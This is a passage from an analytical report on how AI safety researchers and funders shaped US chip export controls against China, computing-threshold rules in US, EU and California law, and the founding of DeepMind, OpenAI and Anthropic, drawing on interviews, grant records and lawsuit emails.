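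A chip had to meet two tests to count as advanced. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. An advanced chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia slowed the connections on the A100 and its successor, the H100, and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

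A year later the department dropped the connection test. It also began to consider performance density, a chip's score divided by its area, so that buyers couldn't just use a larger number of smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below a new limit of 2,400.

| Date | What the government restricted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips that met both tests; equipment for advanced Chinese factories | The A800 and H800 |
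| October 2023 | The A800 and H800; sales to Chinese companies' facilities abroad | The H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips; more equipment made abroad | Equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own, looser rules |
| January 2025 | AI chip sales worldwide, under the "AI diffusion" rule | The Trump administration withdrew this rule in May |

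### From a grant to the White House

Open Philanthropy awarded the $55 million that launched CSET in January 2019. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and before that had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The founding team included the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy. One of CSET's goals was to prepare people for key roles in government, and by 2021 Matheny, Buchanan and their colleagues Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra were all working in the Biden White House.

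CSET's researchers had written a lot about chips by then. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly restrict exports of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, extended the proposal to other chipmaking equipment. The three countries had more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2% of the world's supply.

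The published advice on AI chips themselves was nearly the opposite of what the US government later did. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes. Flynn (2020) warned in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that broad limits on chips would push China to make its own unless strict limits on equipment were already in place. When the US blocked Intel processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used a local design instead, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years.

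So the papers could have been the source of the equipment rules, but not of a nationwide ban on AI chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group already had instructions to work on equipment during the presidential transition. It also describes AI chips as a "critical extension" of that plan.

Buchanan explains the change in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. In 2020, Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. GPT-3 followed within months. Buchanan concluded that computing power was the "fulcrum" of AI, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Washington worried too much about data. If his view of computing power was decisive,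 safety researchers may have influenced the chip ban more through technical work at OpenAI than through CSET's policy papers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy. It found that the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, set out their approach in a strategy paper that cabinet-level officials approved in summer 2021. The staff reasoned that if AI improved exponentially with computing power, a small early restriction would have large effects later. They had an initial plan ready by late 2021.

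The Treasury objected most strongly. Its officials expected China to catch up anyway, and thought America would have more influence if Chinese AI ran on American hardware. Flynn had made a similar argument in 2020. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the Treasury's view, and Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls. President Biden sided with the NSC. He had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands went slowly.

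House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One official told the Carnegie researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August, when Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, the government told the company that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Pelosi's visit may explain why the rules came that autumn, but officials had been working on them for well over a year.

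Most of this history comes from people who are proud of the policy, and the Carnegie researchers warn of "self-aggrandizements" in their interviews. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, is more detached. He told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, were the two most influential institutions outside the government on this question.

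### Would the controls have come anyway?

Some controls on China's chip industry would almost certainly have come even without safety researchers. In 2019, the first Trump administration barred American companies from supplying the Chinese firm Huawei without a licence. Suppliers got around this by shipping from other countries, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced photolithography machines out of China. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Biden's national security adviser says Trump's team started the technology restrictions and Biden's team built them into a full strategy.

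Concern about weapons also created support for controls. Chinese scientists can use supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and in April 2021 the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations for supporting military programmes. The Pentagon worried that China's forces were catching up, and both parties in Congress wanted a harder line on China. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists CSET, the national commission and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as having recommended limits on equipment. The three weren't fully independent, since Matheny also sat on the commission, but such limits had plenty of support outside CSET.

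A ban on selling AI chips to anyone in China would have been less likely without these officials. Trump's measures had mostly targeted individual companies. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* found that the general controls didn't cover graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and that the government had approved most licence applications for the goods they covered. An official worried only about weapons could have blacklisted more laboratories and military suppliers. Stopping sales to internet companies made sense mainly to someone who expected commercial AI to become decisive for national power, and few officials believed that in 2021.

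ChatGPT would have persuaded more of them, so some general limit on AI chips would more likely than not have come by the end of 2024, though it might have been looser. In 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other departments refused. Without Chhabra's team, that proposal might well have succeeded.

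Without the group, a broad ban on AI chips is the control least likely to have come in 2022. Even a prepared team with strong support from Sullivan needed 21 months, from January 2021 to October 2022. If officials had started when ChatGPT came out and taken equally long, they would have finished in August 2024. Public excitement about AI might have cut the 21 months to a year. A reasonable guess is therefore that the group brought the chip ban forward by one to two years.

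The first of those years mattered less because Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023. But the 2022 rules also gave the department a first version to correct. An administration writing its first rules in 2023 would probably have made a similar mistake about connection speed and needed another year to correct it.

Open Philanthropy was responsible for only part of this speed-up. Chhabra, whom several officials described as a key architect of the policy, had worked for the NSC under President Obama and might have returned to it without CSET. Chris McGuire, who also helped design the policy, came from the State Department by way of the national commission. CSET probably mattered most by giving people like Khan two years to study the chip supply chain before they entered government.

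### Was the aim to make AI safer?

Officials gave different reasons for the controls at different times. The 2022 announcement cited nuclear and other weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI, but not the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

Chhabra has since said that weapons were partly just the easiest reason to explain. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says that the development of language models was a big focus in 2022, but people more easily understood that the chips could help to design weapons. He adds that weapons designers use too few chips for export controls to really affect them. Purchasing data support this. CSET's *Silicon Twist* searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and defence companies published for 2020, and found public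 contracts for just 97 AI chips. Secret purchases must have added to that, but a military that needs hundreds or even thousands of chips can smuggle them.

Buchanan insists that the case for the controls did not depend on AI matching human abilities, and that everything in the official justification was true. But Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military argument was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition.

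The private motive that best fits these accounts is a belief that AI would soon be extremely powerful and a wish for America to have the most of it. The safety community shares the belief, but many of its members distrust the wish. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it wrote that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that a "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races much more likely. In September 2022, Sullivan announced that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible", a policy CSET's alumni had spent almost two years working towards.

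Safety researchers had no single position on export controls for the White House to adopt. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) warned that export controls could stoke hostility and that a military race over AI "could be terribly destructive". They suggested that America might need to cooperate with China on AI safety research, but accepted that controls on the equipment and expertise for making AI chips could plausibly work. Leung thanked Flynn for comments on this article, and Flynn thanked Leung in the paper that recommended equipment controls.

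### What happened to Chinese AI

The controls made it harder, but far from impossible, for Chinese companies to get computing power. Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%. By this crude measure, the controls cut China's purchases by 38% compared with what it would have bought if its share had stayed at 21%. The true loss of computing power was probably larger, because the chips Nvidia could legally sell there were worse value for training. Smuggling made up for some of the loss. The Wire China describes growing evidence that people divert AI chips to China, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of this.

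Chinese factories have not made up the shortfall. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leading ones. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Two months later, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

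The equipment controls worked less well than CSET had hoped. Khan and Flynn predicted that strict controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. The government never imposed controls that strict. The 2022 rules did not cover older kinds of equipment, Japan and the Netherlands were slow to act, and Chinese companies stockpiled machines before the rules took effect. The interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* says that sales of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Sullivan accepts that China got more equipment than it would have if America had coerced its allies, but thinks coercion would have damaged those alliances.

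In 2025, the second Trump administration began bargaining with the controls. It stopped sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again in August in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800 by the 2022 formula, more than three times the original limit. The policy of denying China chips of that class had lasted a little over three years. Khan had told The Wire China that unlimited sales of another Nvidia chip then under discussion, which was downgraded but powerful, would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

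The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, but nobody knows what the gap would be without the controls. Chhabra thinks it would be much smaller, since China has the engineers, electricity and money, and mainly lacks chips. He now works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for strong controls, but his argument is a good one, because companies that wanted more chips and had the money for them would probably have benefited from having them.

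### Extra time or a faster race?

Buchanan's best defence of the policy is that a lead in computing power "buys us time". He adds that America earns "zero points" if it wastes that time. Buchanan mostly has in mind using AI for national security, whereas a safety researcher would want developers to use some of the time for testing and safeguards. A lead makes this easier, because OpenAI could stop some of its most important training in 2026 with less fear that a Chinese company would overtake it.

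But American companies also race one another, and the controls do nothing about that. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay a model when it has a clear lead doesn't apply while OpenAI and Google are close behind, however far back China is. The companies may have used any extra time the controls gave them mainly to compete with each other.

Critics also say that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s, and some of its cleverest engineering worked around the slow connections between chips that made the H800 legal to export. This is direct evidence that the limits prompted new methods, and because DeepSeek published them, anyone can use them. It is weaker evidence that the controls helped China overall, because DeepSeek could have used the same methods on better chips, and companies everywhere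 want to cut the cost of training with or without export controls.

China was planning to build up its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, contrary to the related claim that the controls drove it to do so. When Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020, China already planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years. Chhabra dates the decisive shock to Trump's actions against Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE. The 2022 rules probably strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

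The effect on rivalry worries me more than either of these, because managing the risks of advanced AI may eventually require an agreement between the two governments. China answered the controls by restricting exports of important minerals. According to the Carnegie study, the October rules were one of three serious disputes that brought the relationship to a crisis in 2022, along with Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Yet Biden and Xi Jinping met five weeks after the rules came out and opened a high-level channel that lasted. Sullivan argues that keeping the controls narrow avoided the kind of retaliation that followed Trump's 145% tariffs in 2025. That comparison is fair but limited, because if China believes the US wants to hold back its economy, it has less reason to trust the US about anything else.

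CNAS (2023) raised a different objection, which matters particularly to people who hope to regulate AI through hardware. It argued that a ban covering even harmless commercial buyers could erode the dominance of American chip companies, and with it "a key lever for AI governance". If China eventually makes enough good chips of its own, America will no longer be able to enforce safety rules there by controlling the supply. Selling China better chips might delay that, as the Treasury hoped, but Chhabra points out that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology only until it could make its own.

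## How did computing thresholds get into law, and what did they change?

Safety researchers gave lawmakers the idea of regulating AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Staff of the think tank RAND helped draft the first such rule, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No public record shows who picked the threshold numbers. The American threshold probably had little effect before President Trump revoked the order. The European threshold now creates legal duties for the developers of dozens of models, though most of these companies would probably have had similar duties without it.

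### Counting the operations in a training run

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A threshold refers to the total for a whole training run, not to a chip's speed in operations per second, just as a car's mileage differs from its speed. Engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

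The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. The research institute Epoch AI lists the same figure. This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the American one of 10²⁶.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that a training run at the 10^25 threshold cost about $10 million in early 2024, and one at 10^26 about $104 million. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and added 50% for bugs and failed runs.

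| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about current and planned training, and share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
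| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report and, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

The rule of six covers only pretraining. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

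### RAND and the American order

RAND does much of its research for the American government. Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET and the Biden White House, has been its chief executive since 2022. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October. Matheny put the money into policy training, a graduate school, a China research centre and research on emerging technology, so neither gift paid specifically for work on the order.

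Also in April 2023, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott, another former Biden official, circulated a plan to require developers of advanced AI to get licences. He said about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico reported this in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, shortly before Biden signed the order. RAND replied that the plan was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

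Politico followed up in December with a report on the order itself. According to a summary of that report in a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

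Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who wrote the letter, went further, writing that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to the Senate on 19 September 2023. He also accused RAND of helping large AI companies and government censorship. The drafts are good evidence of influence, because few advisers get to supply the text of an order. The match with the testimony is much weaker evidence. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials were presumably well into drafting it, and may have recommended what RAND already knew was coming.

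RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order and that its researchers had provided expertise when asked. This is compatible with Politico's account, since officials could have asked for drafts. By then Buchanan was Biden's special adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had recruited him to help with AI policy. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior staff. If RAND had sent nothing, Buchanan could have found similar advice elsewhere in the same community, so the community deserves more credit or blame than RAND.

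By July 2023, a paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had given 10²⁶ as an example of a threshold above which a model might be dangerous. But 10²⁶ is also the first power of ten above the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵, so several people could have chosen it independently. The White House treated the threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

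### A lower threshold in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and placed very few duties on companies that built general models. After ChatGPT came out, but before anyone had settled on a computing threshold, the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", meaning models that other developers can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators added the threshold late in the talks, to put the heaviest duties on only a few of these models.

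Safety groups disagreed about computing thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a prominent campaigning non-profit, opposed dividing general-purpose systems into classes with different duties. Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that this would let companies escape the rules by changing how they sold their models. That October, the Spanish group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales proposed a threshold of 10²⁴. Bas (2023) noted in *RCG Position Paper* that only seven models were then above it, and wanted a new European AI office to keep revising the number.

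According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range, before agreeing on 10²⁵ in December. The article credits a "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, with introducing the idea, but its footnote cites a paper on the growth of training computation, not a legal proposal. It also says that the Commission guided the agreement, along with proposals from Spain, which was chairing the Council of member governments. The Commission's proposals were not public.

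Most likely, safety researchers supplied the idea of a computing threshold and officials picked a number that suited them. At 10²⁵ operations, the EU law would cover GPT-4 and very little else that existed at the time. The American threshold was high enough to cover only the next generation of models.

### What would lawmakers have used instead?

In Europe, the obvious substitute for a computing threshold was the number of users. The EU already puts extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's users alongside its training computation. But a model has no public users until its developer releases it, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing or using internally.

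Company size is easy to check, and California also used it. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to spare start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue alone would be a poor trigger because a rich company may build only weak models, and a new company with little income may train a very strong model on investors' money.

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but in 2023 evaluators were still inventing them, and they can be run only on a model that is at least partly trained. A law requiring every developer of a general model to run them, as Parliament's version nearly did, would have burdened hundreds of small developers.

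Without a computing threshold, the White House would probably have set no binding requirements. It could have relied on the voluntary commitments it already had from leading companies. The second Trump administration took that approach in 2026, when it set up voluntary government reviews of "covered frontier" models before release, as The Record reported.

Google and OpenAI would have had duties under nearly any European law that covered AI models. The choice of threshold matters more for companies like France's Mistral, which has much less money but has trained models that Epoch AI estimates took just over 10²⁵ operations.

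### Which duties have taken effect

The American order lasted less than 15 months. According to *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024), no publicly known model exceeded 10²⁶ in April 2024, although one seemed to exceed the biological threshold. The first model known to pass 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025 (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025), a month after Trump revoked the order. Companies also had to report planned training, so the government probably learned of some large runs in advance. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and there is no public sign that a report led officials to act.

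The executive order's computing threshold also appeared in the short-lived AI diffusion rule and in California's vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 made it state law after the order was revoked. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded the threshold in October 2025.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ and could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33 were above 10²⁶, though the estimate for one of them was speculative. Epoch forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact current count, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computing they use to train their models.

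Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### Is an operation count a measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. ABC News quotes both in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* Horowitz's point is weak against these laws, since they require developers to report and test large models but don't forbid building them.

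Hooker's objection is harder to answer, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* includes an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a language model of a given ability every nine months. If that rate held, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would have needed only a sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

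DeepSeek's models show that this can happen. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, needed comparatively little further training, so it is probably below that threshold too, though above the Spanish group's 10²⁴.

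New training methods cause further problems for the thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues found that the link between pretraining computation and ability had weakened. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve by doing more computation when they answer, which a count of training computation leaves out. Developers also train models on text from other models, and it can be unclear which models' operations should count.

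Heim, who co-wrote that study, replies that a threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny, not settle how governments treat a model. An operation count has two advantages as a first filter. Cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's secrets, and a developer who trains with less computation to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model. Brookings notes that some observers still expect companies to stop just short of 10²⁶ operations. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the count "sort of the best thing we have", a year after his organisation opposed separate classes of model.

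This is a good defence of having a threshold, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Lawmakers would have to lower it as methods improve if they wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, or raise it as training runs grow if they wanted to cover only the leading models. Erben and colleagues recommend the second approach, aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means accepting that models below the threshold will gain dangerous abilities that only leading models used to have.

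Negotiators chose the European threshold in a few weeks of 2023, and others have since copied it. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can start the change itself without reopening the law. As of April 2026 it had not committed to a change, though tens more models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

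## Did early warnings about AI help create the leading AI companies?

Warnings about advanced AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence is best for OpenAI, because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public. At DeepMind, excitement about AI mattered at least as much as fear of it. Together the three companies probably brought powerful language models forward by about eight months, though anything from two months to three years is defensible. This is in addition to any speed-up from RLHF, which was estimated on the assumption that OpenAI existed.

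### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, often called AGI. Legg had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the safety community, reports in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Legg wrote on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001, and later on LessWrong. Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong in 2011. But these posts don't show that Yudkowsky got Legg interested in building AI, since Legg was already a researcher in the field, with a 2008 doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*.

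Yudkowsky's circle did help DeepMind raise money. In 2006 he had co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who also donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Torres says Hassabis then asked for money at Thiel's house and got $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year, after Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AI could wipe out humanity.

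Torres infers that without the summit DeepMind might never have got started, "or at least not when it did". A later start is much more likely. A LessWrong *Book review* of the same history says Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and mainstream. If so, the founders could probably have found ordinary investors within two or three years.

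It is also hard to call Thiel's investment a response to a warning. The summit covered both the promise and the danger of AI, SL4's description of itself included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Yudkowsky's institute had started out trying to speed up AI. In this community, DeepMind's founders found people, some of them rich, who thought general AI was possible, which few investors believed in 2010.

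### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both read Bostrom before they founded OpenAI. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a blog post in early 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) points out that Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, months before they co-founded OpenAI.

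On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

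Musk sounded just as worried. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 email in which Musk called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and offered to take time away from Tesla and SpaceX. He was particularly afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

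These emails are good evidence because the founders wrote them years before they fell out, though both sides in the lawsuit influenced which ones became public. Later accounts are less reliable. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and the story puts him at the centre of the company's creation. Altman told Musk "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" in a 2023 text message quoted by Fortune (2026), but he was trying to calm a quarrel. The trial did not settle who was right about OpenAI's original purpose, because the jury rejected Musk's claims on the grounds that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

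None of these emails mentions Yudkowsky. Altman credited him in 2023, tweeting that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Torres, who quotes the tweet approvingly, admits that Altman was partly trolling. So there is strong evidence that the general idea of dangerous AI influenced the founders, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky himself did.

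Some retellings go well beyond the documents. In 2017, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this fear in an interview. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025) presented his description as a claim that Hassabis had planned to be an "AGI dictator". The emails are evidence only of what OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis might do.

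Without the early warnings, Musk and Altman probably wouldn't have started OpenAI, a non-profit set up to compete with Google. They might still have started some other AI laboratory, since both were ambitious and AI was fashionable by 2015. OpenAI's mission also made it easier to hire people. In February 2016, Brockman wrote that one researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 and a small amount of Y Combinator stock.

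### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, when OpenAI was a little over a year old, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research but was offered general funding instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the grant to OpenAI. The case for it depended on the partnership, not on what OpenAI would do with the money. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI capable of transforming the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to get to know leading researchers and make safety work more respectable. The write-up does not discuss whether the money might speed up AI.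 It discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

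The money seems to have mattered more than that. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk as a non-profit and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about 22% of the total. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 in July 2017, at a cost of $17 to $18 million over the first year. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. A month later, Musk withheld his usual quarterly $5 million.

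Still, OpenAI would very likely have survived without the grant. It had well-known researchers and rich backers, and in 2016 Microsoft had offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million. With less money, it would probably have sought investors before 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm, so the grant could even have slowed its growth into a business. Field's list of exhibits contains a hint of this. In September 2017, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's role.

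The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Landau-Taylor says that from 2015, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences. Because Open Philanthropy is closely tied to the movement, a young researcher worried about AI had good reason to take its largest AI grant as a recommendation of the recipient.

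### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. Salon reports that Tallinn put in $25 million and led the first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Another early backer was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX soon invested $500 million. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors until his arrest for fraud. Torres also quotes a New York Times article saying that many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists.

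It is clear where the people and money came from, but the founders' motives are less well documented, because there is no public set of emails like OpenAI's. Landau-Taylor writes that the founders justified their decision with ideas about alignment from the Rationalists, the community around LessWrong. That is plausible for people who had worked on safety for years, but people also leave companies because they disagree about strategy or don't trust the boss. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

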